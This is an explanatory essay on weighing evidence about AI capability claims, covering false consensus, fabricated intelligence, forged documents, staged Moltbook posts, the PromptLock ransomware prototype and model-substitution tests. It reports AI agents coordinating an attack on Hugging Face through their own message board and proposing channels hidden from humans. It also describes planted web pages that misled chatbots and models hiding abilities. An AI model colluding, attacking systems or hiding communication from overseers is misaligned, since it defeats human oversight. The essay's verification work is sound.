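In the middle row, Bailey disagreed with Campbell even though she knew he had found no sabotage. If he were right, she would be unlikely to make that mistake, so her report deserves more weight than his. An outside evaluator who reads a developer's reassuring results and still reports a danger is in a similar position, as METR was when it partly disagreed with Anthropic's risk report.

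The advantage depends heavily on the assumed error rates. Pilditch and colleagues asked 200 people in the United States how much reading Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate. The median answers were 15% if Campbell was right and 36% if he was wrong. With those figures, the 84% in the table becomes about 81% and the 60% becomes about 52%, so the advantage almost disappears.

The participants also struggled to apply their own assumptions. They had to say whether the dependent or the independent version gave more support for sabotage, or whether the two were equal. Their answers matched what their assumed error rates implied 34% of the time after Bailey's report alone and 36% of the time when the reports disagreed, compared with 33% for guessing. They tended to choose the independent version even when, by their own figures, the dependent one gave more support.

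Two positive results from one instrument can confirm a claim more strongly than one from each of two instruments, because the second result is also evidence that the instrument works. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in 2003, as Pilditch and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper.

For example, suppose a laboratory has an untested scoring program with a 20% chance of working. If it works, it is always right. If it's broken, it reports success at random one time in five. Two successes from this program have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while one success from each of two such programs has a combined ratio of about 5.1. If each program had a 50% chance of working, the two programs would provide stronger evidence than the one, with a ratio of 36 compared with 26.

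Repetition helps here only because a broken program rarely reports success twice in a row. If it always reported success, as in the example of the doubtful origin, a second result would add nothing. An evaluator should therefore ask how the existing method would fail before choosing between repeating it and using a new one.

### Whether readers discount repetition

More than 80% of 45 blogs that deny climate change relied on a single writer who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had done no original research. Psychologists call this kind of agreement a false consensus. They have tested whether readers discount it, and they disagree about the answer.

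*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments, each with 240 people in the United States. In the first, two-thirds of the participants read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. For half of them, the four positive articles cited four different experts (a true consensus). For the other half, all four cited the same expert (a false consensus). The remaining third of the participants read only one article on each side.

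The participants then rated their confidence in the claim from 0 to 100. On average, people shown a true consensus were 15 points more confident than people who read two articles, and people shown a false consensus were 13 points more confident. Participants could generally remember which experts the articles had cited, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

| Experiment | Points added by true consensus | Points added by false consensus |
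|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| 3. As in 1, but with questions about the sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
| 4. As in 1, counting only people who had called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| 5. News articles on a bear at a school, citing students | 23 | 4 |

The fourth experiment casts the most doubt on whether good advice is enough. Before reading the articles, half of the participants stated that articles with separate sources were more believable than articles with a shared one. Yet even in this half, consensus from separate sources and consensus from a shared source did not differ significantly in their effect.

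Readers in the bear experiment also saw five articles, but these readers largely discounted repeated claims from one student. Perhaps this was because anyone present could have seen a bear, whereas economists have to interpret data.

The results don't show that people treat the two kinds of consensus as exactly equal. True consensus had the larger effect in each of the first four experiments, and the six-point gap in the fourth came from only about 40 people in each group. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference. When Yousif and colleagues removed the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings in the third experiment, the remaining ratings suggested that people partly discounted false consensus.

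It is also unclear whether the readers made a mistake. Four economists who agree may all have used the same government figures, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. When four journalists cite the same economist, they may have chosen her because she is the best, so the repetition may be some evidence too. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to weaken this second explanation, but acknowledged that students might also have chosen the most persuasive source.

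Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, tested the first explanation in three experiments by making it clear that the separate sources really were separate. The researchers' university, UNSW, describes the designs in *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022). The first experiment used articles about an invented tax policy. When the researchers told readers that the experts had used different data and methods, true consensus became more convincing than false consensus.

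In the second experiment, 200 people saw invented Twitter posts about an election in a fictional country. Several posts predicted the same winner, citing either one pollster or several who had clearly collected their own data. The third experiment repeated this with 365 more people and added posts by individuals, who endorsed the polls with emojis. In both experiments, people gave more weight to several pollsters than to one.

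Readers still gave the repeated poll some weight, and UNSW reports two possible reasons. Repetition may make a claim feel familiar, or readers may assume that everyone cites the same pollster because that pollster is the best. Giving the poll weight for the first reason would be an error, but the second might be sensible if the people citing the poll had compared it with others.

The number of repetitions matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed participants made-up posts about genetically modified crops. Participants saw one post on each side, then three batches of three posts, all on the same side. The added posts cited either new experts or the same one. Confidence rose after the first batch in both groups, then kept rising for people who saw new experts and levelled off for people who saw the same one. Two experiments,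 with 132 and 146 people in the final analyses, had similar results.

By Bayes' rule, people in the second group stopped too late, since the first batch of repeats should have added little or nothing. But they did stop, which the earlier experiments could not have shown because they had at most four articles on one side. Both experiments used a single topic on which most people have no strong opinion, and the researchers excluded participants who failed checks on their memory of the posts. Ordinary readers who pay less attention to names might not stop so soon.

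A broader test suggests that most people need help taking shared sources into account. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), 78 US adults judged 60 real claims after reading invented social media posts. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, but most were insensitive to whether the posters had relied on separate sources. Connor Desai and colleagues report that 23% consistently preferred independent sources.

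These experiments suggest that readers can discount repetition but often don't unless someone points out how the sources are connected. A person briefing an official on an AI claim should therefore write "nine articles, all based on one company's test" instead of just listing the articles. If two laboratories ran separate tests, the briefing should explain how they were separate, since readers may otherwise assume that both used the same data.

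### Language models and repeated claims

Many people ask chatbots to summarise the news, so it matters whether language models discount repeated claims. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a related experiment by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation.

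All seven models sometimes agreed with a false statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 0.08% of its replies and GPT-3.5 in 12.3%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but by the fiftieth repetition it affirmed 18. When the researchers used escalating arguments instead, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies, though some of these were sarcastic and the people scoring them often disagreed.

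Four of the models corrected all their earlier false answers when the researchers presented those answers in a new conversation. This suggests that the earlier conversation had influenced the models' answers, although some models had made few errors to correct. Starting a new conversation is an easy precaution for someone checking a capability claim, but it won't help if the search results all repeat the same original source.

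The seven models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also tested one user insisting on a falsehood rather than many outlets repeating one source. A closer test would give a current model ten articles that cite one evaluator, then ten that cite different evaluators, and compare its confidence in the claim across the two sets.

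## Detecting fabricated and laundered evidence

A reader who correctly counts the sources and discounts repetition can still believe something that one person made up. However many people relay a report, the chance that someone fabricated it limits how credible it can be, so it helps to look for fabrication early. The most useful check depends on what somebody faked.

### Invented testimony

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi asylum seeker, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him under the code name Curveball. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies relied mainly on those reports when they concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell described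 the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. Investigators found no trace of them after the war, and in 2011 Alwan admitted on television that he had invented everything (Ferguson, *Misinformed*, 2023).

Nobody had established that Alwan was ever in a position to see what he described. DIA officers regarded themselves as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts. The analysts found his story detailed and technically sound, which showed only that he understood some engineering. The CIA couldn't question him because the Germans refused access. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), he spoke in English and Arabic, and the Americans received his words after they had been translated into German and back into English.

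Satellite images seemed to confirm Alwan's account because they showed buildings where he had placed them. Margaret Henoch, a CIA manager who doubted him, objected in December 2002 that the images proved only that he had been there. Similarly, a source may really work at an AI company without having seen the test he describes.

Alwan's story did contain a detail that analysts could check, and it was wrong. He said that trailers drove in and out of a site near Baghdad, but satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he described. Two foreign intelligence services noticed this in 2001. American analysts set it aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. Once they accepted that kind of explanation, almost nothing could count against the story. Someone who is sure that a model has a dangerous capability can similarly explain every failed test by supposing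 that the model hid its ability. Models can hide abilities, but the claim that one did so needs its own evidence.

Once investigators could check Alwan's past, they exposed him quickly and without needing any knowledge of biology. Jerry Watson went to Baghdad in September 2003 and first visited Alwan's old boss, who told him that Alwan had walked out at the end of 1994. Watson told SpyTalk that after two days in the city he knew the story was false. According to other accounts, the employer fired Alwan in 1995, the year the secret programme supposedly began. Travel records later showed that Alwan was abroad in 1998, the year he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers.

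Powell also told the United Nations that other sources had corroborated the account. The agencies did have three others, but they had contributed very little:

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA decided in 2004 that he had made them up |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took back his account in October 2003 |
| A defector supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
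| A fourth source | 1 | Most details remain classified |

The October 2002 assessment cited "multiple sensitive sources", and a reader could have discovered the imbalance by asking how many reports each had provided. Britain similarly had many reports from one source, received through a foreign service, and a new report from someone else. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official investigation led by Sir John Chilcot, quotes a 2004 British review that judged the new report "complementary to rather than confirming" the others.

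Iraqi exiles were also telling their stories to journalists, so the press and the intelligence agencies could appear to confirm each other when both were relying on the same person. In December 2001 the *New York Times* published a defector's claim to have visited at least 20 secret weapons sites. Ahmad Chalabi, who led the Iraqi National Congress and wanted the US to overthrow Saddam Hussein, admitted introducing the defector to both reporters and officials. Ferguson suspects that Chalabi's group was also behind Curveball, but the CIA looked for a connection after the war and found none.

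### A witness who had said nothing

An intermediary deceived MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. In September 2002, the agency issued reports from a source who claimed to be relaying information from an Iraqi who knew about chemical weapons. The weapons supposedly held nerve agents in "linked hollow glass spheres", according to Chemistry World's *Claim that nerve agents were stored in glass beads*.

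The Iraq Inquiry found that, within weeks, somebody had pointed out to MI6 that chemical munitions don't normally contain glass, and that the 1996 action film *The Rock* had wrongly shown nerve agents in glass beads. The film's mistake made the resemblance more suspicious, because a source describing a real weapon would be much less likely to reproduce a film's error by chance than a detail it had got right.

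MI6 reissued the material in April 2003 with a note on its resemblance to the film, but added that it had "no reason to dismiss the bulk" of the material. The Iraq Inquiry saw no evidence that the original readers had heard about the film before then. In June MI6 officers finally met the Iraqi, who had worked on chemical weapons before 1991 but denied providing any of the information. MI6 concluded that its source had "lied from the outset", according to the BBC's *Chilcot report*.

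People who write about AI often depend on intermediaries, such as a contact who says that "an engineer on the team" saw a model copy itself. The best check is to speak to the engineer. If that is impossible, the writer can send the engineer a question through the contact, as long as the contact couldn't answer it alone and someone else can confirm the answer. Searching films, novels and published thought experiments for the story's odder details is also worthwhile, because there is plenty of fiction about dangerous AI to borrow from.

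### Forged documents

The forged Niger papers described the sale of 500 tons of uranium to Iraq. A foreign intelligence service had told the CIA about the deal in late 2001 and early 2002, and one of its reports included what it called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. A retyped text leaves out the letterheads and signatures that can reveal a forgery, so the CIA needed to see the papers themselves. An Italian journalist gave a set to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. State Department analysts soon warned that the papers might be fake, but CIA analysts waited months before asking for copies and continued to brief officials on the deal without mentioning the doubts.

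The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, recognised the forgery as soon as it examined copies in early 2003. Its inspectors found misspellings, wrong titles for officials, forged signatures and faulty stamps. The agreement cited an outdated legal provision. Another passage mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that anyone could have checked on a calendar and found was a Friday.

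Forgers can now use chatbots to avoid most spelling mistakes, so comparing a document with outside facts is more useful than looking for such errors. Someone who receives a leaked test report on an AI model can check whether that version existed on the test date and whether the named testers then worked for the organization that reportedly ran the test. They can also check the arithmetic. A success rate of 83% is impossible in 20 attempts, because 16 successes would be 80% and 17 would be 85%. A signed log would make much of this checking unnecessary.

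Exposing the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never wanted the uranium. A former prime minister of Niger said he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and assumed it wanted to discuss buying uranium, though he let the subject drop. By June 2003 the CIA had reviewed the remaining evidence and decided that it was not enough to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. When a document supporting a claim turns out to be forged, the right approach is to judge the claim on the other evidence, as the CIA did here.

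### Staged AI behaviour

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents could post and people were only supposed to read. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents founded a religion, complained about their owners and proposed private channels that humans couldn't read. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the site as "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". Many readers took the screenshots as evidence that AI systems had begun to plot together.

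Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the danger of AI, traced three of the most popular screenshots about secret communication. Two led to accounts whose human owners were marketing messaging apps for AI agents. The third showed a post that did not exist. Real examples of plotting would have supported the institute's campaign, so his finding deserves extra weight.

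The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook's database was open to outsiders. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to only about 17,000 people, and nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. Until Moltbook secured the database, a stranger could also have edited existing posts. Even a screenshot that matched a live page was therefore weak evidence that an agent had written the post.

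The researcher Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Agents on Moltbook typically became active on a regular schedule, but an owner could tell one to post at any time. Li examined six episodes that had attracted wide attention and could trace none of them to a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts that posted at irregular times, one showed a mixed pattern, and two began with accounts that had posted too little to judge. Irregular timing is indirect evidence, because an owner may have set an unusual schedule, but it was the best available without access to the owners' instructions.

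These findings discredit the most famous examples, but many agents did post on Moltbook without help, and some of what they wrote was probably sinister. Even a genuine sinister post mainly shows that a language model can write like a robot in a science fiction story, especially when its owner or the surrounding posts encourage it. To establish that an agent was plotting, an investigator would need its instructions and a record of what it did next. OpenAI's agents left such records in July 2026, when they coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through their own message board. The attack came within six months of the Moltbook hoaxes and showed that agents can conspire, even though the most famous Moltbook examples were discredited.

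### Real software with the wrong story

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock sent instructions to a freely available OpenAI model and ran the programs the model wrote, which searched for, copied and encrypted files. ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a file-scanning website, and had not seen it used in an attack. The company cautioned that it looked like a proof of concept, but many headlines left that out.

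Researchers at New York University then contacted ESET to say that PromptLock was theirs. They had built it for a study of how language models could run ransomware attacks and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. ESET updated its announcement and said that the university's prototype closely resembled the files it had found.

The original story combined several claims, and only some of them survived:

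| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| PromptLock uses a language model to write its attack programs | True: ESET examined the files, and the researchers explained the design |
| A model can carry out the main stages of a ransomware attack | True under the researchers' laboratory conditions |
| Criminals made PromptLock | False |
| Someone used it against a victim | ESET reported no attacks |

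The software was genuine, so examining its code more closely would not have been enough to establish where it came from. An investigator also needed to ask who had uploaded it, whether anyone had been attacked, and how the attacker expected to be paid. The ransom instructions gave a Bitcoin address associated with the currency's unknown creator, so an ordinary criminal could not have collected money there.

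A claim of authorship needs checking as well, since a person could claim somebody else's malware for publicity or to protect its maker. Real authors can usually produce source code and versions that predate the upload. In this case, the correction made the criminal threat look smaller but strengthened the evidence of the capability, because outsiders could now read how the researchers had tested it.

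### A vendor's figure under a university's name

The 2025 working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* examined more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed 80.83% of those in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI". Researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management wrote it with employees of Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. MIT Sloan then published an article announcing that 80% of ransomware attacks now used AI.

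The article made a stronger claim than the paper. This way of counting would include every attack by a gang that once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, because that gang is a threat actor that uses AI. Supporting the article's version would have required evidence about each attack, such as recovered prompts or a program that called a language model. A victim's files rarely contain such evidence, so anyone offering a precise percentage should explain how they obtained the figure.

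Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, objected that the paper labelled almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence. He said he tracked many of the groups himself and the label was wrong. The paper included Emotet, malware he said had been defunct for years. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, also ridiculed the paper's methods. MIT took the paper down in the autumn of 2025 and posted a notice that an updated version was coming. Michael Siegel, one of the MIT researchers, defended the broader point that criminals were using AI more and that somebody ought to measure it.

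The paper disclosed Safe Security's involvement by listing its employees among the authors. But people shortened the citation to "MIT", which dropped the company's name and had much the same effect as laundering. A reader can guard against this by looking up every author's employer and asking whether anyone outside the project reviewed the work. A working paper has usually not been reviewed by a journal, even if it carries a famous university's logo.

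### Invented references

Language models sometimes make up references that look real, with a plausible title, a real journal and the name of an expert in the field. Hale (2026) reported in June, in *A major KPMG report on AI*, that KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, had published a report full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero warned that invented citations were becoming more common. It sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it stands to profit from that concern, but readers don't have to take its word because anyone can look up a reference.

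A case in Australia shows how people catch these errors. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on automated penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found more references to works that didn't exist, and the report contained an invented quotation from a judge. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund part of its fee.

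To check a reference, a reader can search for the exact title and then look at the contents page of the cited journal issue. If the paper isn't there, the named author can usually confirm whether it exists. A wrong year or page number may be an ordinary mistake. Software can automate the search, but somebody still has to read the paper, because a writer can miscite a real one, as Greenberg found in the research on muscle disease.

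A claim with an invented reference may still be true, but the writer never read the source, so readers should doubt the other references too. If a claim about a model's ability to design a virus relies on a paper that doesn't exist, readers can trace it only to the person who wrote it.

### Planted web pages

In early 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a false article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a nonexistent contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. He also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the interview, Google's AI summary described two of them by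 name.

The trick probably worked because nobody else had written about either subject. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* points out that AI search tools may rely on a single page. Germain expects chatbots to do well on subjects that many pages cover, such as Plato's main ideas, and badly on recent events and product recommendations. A claim about what a new AI model can do is often both recent and a kind of product recommendation. For the first few hours, the only pages about the claim may come from the model's developer or from a company that sells protection against the model.

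Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried and failed to displace Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris. Germain thinks she failed mainly because other pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article exposing it as false. This is his guess from one failed attempt, but it suggests that debunking a story can make it easier for a chatbot to find.

Germain's main advice is to find the page that originally supplied the information. He has seen chatbots give no link, or link to a page that doesn't contain the claim. If the page does contain it, the reader still has to ask who owns the site and how the writer knew.

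### Recalling a bad report

Someone who discovers a fabrication still has to reach the people who believed it. Intelligence services do this in two steps. A fabrication notice warns recipients that a source invented his information, and a recall withdraws the reports that came from him. The DIA issued a notice about the defector from the Iraqi National Congress in May 2002, but it did not recall his report on mobile laboratories or attach the notice to it. An analyst who opened the report later saw no warning, and would have had to remember the notice and realise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious.

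Analysts began using the report again in July 2002, and it contributed to the October assessment and to Powell's speech in February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the information under discussion came from that defector. The DIA later began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. This warns people who open the report itself, but the agency can warn readers of briefings based on the report only if it has recorded which briefings used which reports.

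Warnings about Curveball were even less formal. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, says that a German official told him in the autumn of 2002 that the source might be a fabricator, and that he warned the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before Powell spoke. In *Statement of John E. McLaughlin* (2005), McLaughlin replied that he had no memory of the conversation and argued that officers should have immediately turned the German warning into a formal notice. That was good advice, whoever is right about the conversation, because a written notice would have left less room for dispute. The CIA did not recall Curveball's reports until May 2004, though Prados quotes a former CIA officer who dates the official notice to June.

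MI6 withdrew the reports from its own fabricator on 29 July 2003. It notified most of the original recipients, but not the prime minister's office, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. The next day the head of MI6 wrote to the prime minister that he was confident the pre-war intelligence picture "will be proved correct". The Inquiry concluded that MI6 had a responsibility to tell key recipients promptly, both when doubts arose about an important source and when it withdrew his intelligence.

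MI6 was right to tell recipients in its withdrawal that losing the source did "not necessarily invalidate" the reports' contents. As with the Niger papers, a reader should judge the claim on the remaining evidence.

A bad claim can keep spreading after its source is deleted. After MIT took down the ransomware paper, the 80% figure kept appearing on security companies' blogs and in lists of statistics, usually attributed to MIT with no mention of the withdrawal. Removing the paper also made it harder for readers to see what was wrong with it. Scientific journals usually keep a retracted paper online and mark it clearly, but even this has limited effect. In 2020, Jodi Schneider and colleagues examined citations of a clinical trial that a journal had retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of the 112 later citations they could assess, 107 did not mention the retraction.

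An organisation that withdraws a claim about an AI model therefore has to go looking for its readers. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model broke into 17 of 20 test networks, then discovers that its scoring program counted failed attempts as successes. It could issue this notice:

"On 3 March we reported that version 2 of this model broke into 17 of 20 test networks. We withdraw that result because our scoring program counted failures as successes. We don't yet know the correct number. Our separate finding that the model can write convincing phishing emails is unaffected. Please send this notice to anyone you shared the result with, and tell us about any decision that relied on it."

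The evaluator should put the notice at the top of the original page, above the old text, so that people and chatbots that find the claim also find the withdrawal. It should then send the notice to everyone who received the report, including those who saw a confidential draft, and ask each to reply. It should phone any regulator who used the result to restrict the model, because an email to a general address may never reach the person who signed the order.

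The evaluator can find readers who were never on the list by following citations forward from the report to whoever cited it, and then to whoever cited them. It should search for "17 of 20" as well as its own name, since many people who repeated the claim will have left out the name. News outlets can add a correction to the original story instead of publishing a separate one that few of the story's readers will see. The evaluator should repeat the search a few months later, because analysts began reusing the Iraqi defector's report only two months after the DIA had warned them about him.

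## Reproducing and authenticating a test result

An honest evaluator can publish a wrong result, as the one in the last example did when its scoring program counted failures as successes. Outsiders can catch this kind of mistake only if they know how the evaluator ran the test. With enough detail, they can repeat the test, compare the model with something else, and check that nobody has altered the records.

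### What to request with a result

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model broke into a test network in 3 of 10 attempts. A reader who wants to rely on that figure should request nine details. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and the standard covers most of these details at least in part.

| Request | Why it matters | What STREAM requires |
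|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The released model may be stronger or weaker than the tested one | The versions tested, and an estimate of how any earlier version differs from the released one |
| Access level | A tester who can retrain a model may find abilities that an ordinary user can't reach | No separate criterion |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like inability | The active safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to get past them |
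| Prompts and tools | Better ones can raise the success rate | Both, plus limits on running time or length of answers |
| Number of attempts | A rate based on 10 attempts is much less precise than one based on 1,000 | The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty |
| Full transcripts | They reveal shortcuts, such as a password left in a test file | One example question and answer |
| Scoring rule | "Broke in" might mean finding a flaw or reading a secret file | How the answer key came about, and who or what did the marking |
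| Human help | A hint at the hardest step can produce the whole result | No separate criterion |
| Failed runs | An evaluator could report its best ten attempts out of fifty | Results under other major test conditions, or a statement that there were none |

The transcripts are usually the most valuable item, because an outsider can use them to check several of the other items. They show the prompts, the refusals and any message in which a person helped. The number of attempts also needs a careful definition. Some evaluators give a model five tries at each task and count only the best, so a model that succeeds once in ten tries would appear to succeed 41% of the time.

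McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. This probably explains why it has no criterion for human help, which matters more in a long break-in. They expect the standard to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

The reports that developers publish with their models often leave out basic facts about method. Developers also change published tests. OpenAI, for example, turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures into an open-ended one when it tested its o3 model. The new version was more realistic but also harder, so a reader who compared o3's score with older multiple-choice scores would underrate the model.

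STREAM recommends testing models both with and without safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous questions may answer them once someone finds a way around its safeguards, so a test with safeguards on can make it look harmless. Testing only the unrestricted version can also mislead, because removing safeguards sometimes makes a model less capable.

The standard also calls for developers to report which scores would count as evidence for or against a capability, and whether they decided this before the test. In one of its examples, a score below 60% on a fairly easy laboratory quiz is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence of that skill. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a stricter routine. The institute, which tests models for the UK government, writes and approves its methods, scoring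 rules and a draft report before testing starts.

McCaslin and colleagues score a report on their 28 criteria, giving one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. A high total shows only that the developer described the test well, so a developer that openly describes a poor test can get full marks.

### Running the test again

If the model's true success rate is 3 in 10, each new attempt fails 70% of the time. Five new attempts would all fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten would all fail about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Five failed attempts are therefore only weak evidence against the original result.

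Luck could explain the disagreement even after ten failures. The 3% figure assumes that the reported success rate is exactly right, but the evaluator estimated it from only ten attempts. If both teams really had the same chance of success, whatever it was, and together had three successes in 20 attempts, all three would fall among the first team's ten attempts about one time in ten.

Reproducing a rare success takes far more attempts. If a model succeeds on average once in 100 tries, a team needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a success. An attacker who can try as many times has the same chance, so a low success rate is no reason to ignore a capability when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker.

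All these figures assume that the attempts are independent. If a team uses the same bad prompt ten times, its ten failures may provide little more evidence than one.

A rerun may also fail because the second team has worse prompts, fewer tools or less time than the first. Suppose the claim is that a model succeeds at a task 3 times in 10, and the second team fails in all ten of its attempts. If its methods are as good as the first team's, ten failures are about 35 times more likely if the model can't do the task than if the claim is true. But if there is a 40% chance that the second team's methods are too weak to succeed at all, ten failures would happen about 42% of the time even if the claim is true (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.028), and they would reduce the odds of the claim by only a little more than half.

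The second team may also fail to reproduce the result because the model has changed. A developer can adjust a model's safeguards or hidden instructions without changing its name, so the second team should record the exact version and date and count how many of its failures were refusals.

An easier task can help separate these explanations. The second team could give the model a simple break-in that it completed every time in the first team's transcripts. If the model fails this too, then probably either the second team's setup is faulty or the model is different. If it passes the easy task but keeps failing the hard one, the original result becomes more doubtful.

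A rerun can reproduce a wrong result if both teams used the same faulty scoring program. Someone should therefore score a sample of the transcripts by hand, which is possible even after the developer has withdrawn the model. The AI Security Institute also warns that testers can overestimate a model by refining their prompts on the same tasks they use to score it, so it keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

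### Comparing the model with something else

A result can be reproducible and still not matter much. Suppose a new model breaks into 12 of 20 test networks. Attackers gain very little from it if last year's model breaks into 11 and a person with an ordinary scanning program and no AI model breaks into 10, but they gain a great deal if those figures are 2 and 1. A reader who sees only the new model's result can't tell which is the case.

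A comparison with an older or weaker model is fair only if the testers put as much effort into that model as into the new one. If the testers spent three weeks improving the new model's prompts and one afternoon on the old model's, some of the apparent progress comes from their work on the prompts. The AI Security Institute regularly runs its tests on publicly available models to get figures for comparison, and regards how much effort to spend on each as a key question.

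Comparing results with and without a model shows whether the model adds anything to the tools people already have. The institute does this through human uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others use existing tools such as internet search. The groups need similar skills, equal time and the same incentive to try hard. The 2023 exercise in which students questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic had no comparison group using existing tools.

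The evaluator can check the test itself by submitting a program that does nothing, or a tiny model that couldn't plausibly succeed. If either one passes, the scoring program is broken or the task gives away its answer. This check takes a few minutes and would have caught the mistake in the 17 of 20 example.

An older model's success at the same task doesn't make the new one safe, because both may be dangerous and earlier testers may have missed the danger in the older one. People who learn that a rival model can do the same thing, as in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, still have to decide whether to restrict one model, both or neither.

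### Checking which model answered

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama with extra training, and called it the best open model in the world. Outsiders who downloaded the model couldn't reproduce its published scores. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private online version, which scored higher.

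Users then questioned an online version and concluded that it was passing their messages to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied this and later attributed some of the inflated scores to a bug in the testing code. The people who tested the private version could not settle the matter because they could see its answers but not the model that produced them.

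Researchers have since developed statistical tests for this problem. The tests are usually aimed at companies that resell access to a well-known model but substitute a cheaper one to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an early study in which Gao and colleagues compared text from services offering Llama models with text from the original model files. For a third of the services, the text differed from the original model's. This does not necessarily mean fraud, because honest services choose their own settings, which also affect the text.

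Some newer tests need very little text. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each gives certain answers more often than others, so a tester can ask for a random number many times and compare the pattern of answers with a stored pattern. *One Token Is Enough* uses single-word answers of this kind to identify models.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that sends five questions 50 times each. The researchers tried it on 16 models, using each as a secret replacement for each of the others. The test distinguished honest services from replacements in all 240 combinations, including pairs from the same family. In this experiment, however, the replacement answered every question.

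A service that sends only one question in ten to a cheaper model is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The tester runs a trusted copy of the claimed model, so the method works only on models whose files are available. She collects 200 answers from the service and calculates how surprising each would be if the claimed model had written it:

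z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ typical variation

Unusual settings on an honest service tend to shift all the scores together, so the tester first corrects for the overall shift. She then counts the answers that still have a z above 3 and flags the service if there are more of them than an honest service would normally produce.

The test's false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 honest services. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, even with 400 answers. That substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, running on the developer's own platform. This gap matters when checking a capability claim, because a switch between two versions of the same model is one of the likelier reasons for a failed rerun.

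*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) adds that a service can hide a substitute model by switching to it partway through a conversation, while the claimed model's earlier text is still in the context. Testers can avoid some of these problems by using the developer's own service and saving the version name with every answer, but later readers still have to trust those records.

### Showing that nobody changed the records

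Cryptography can make changes to a record detectable. The methods build on one another, and a small evaluator could use most of them today.

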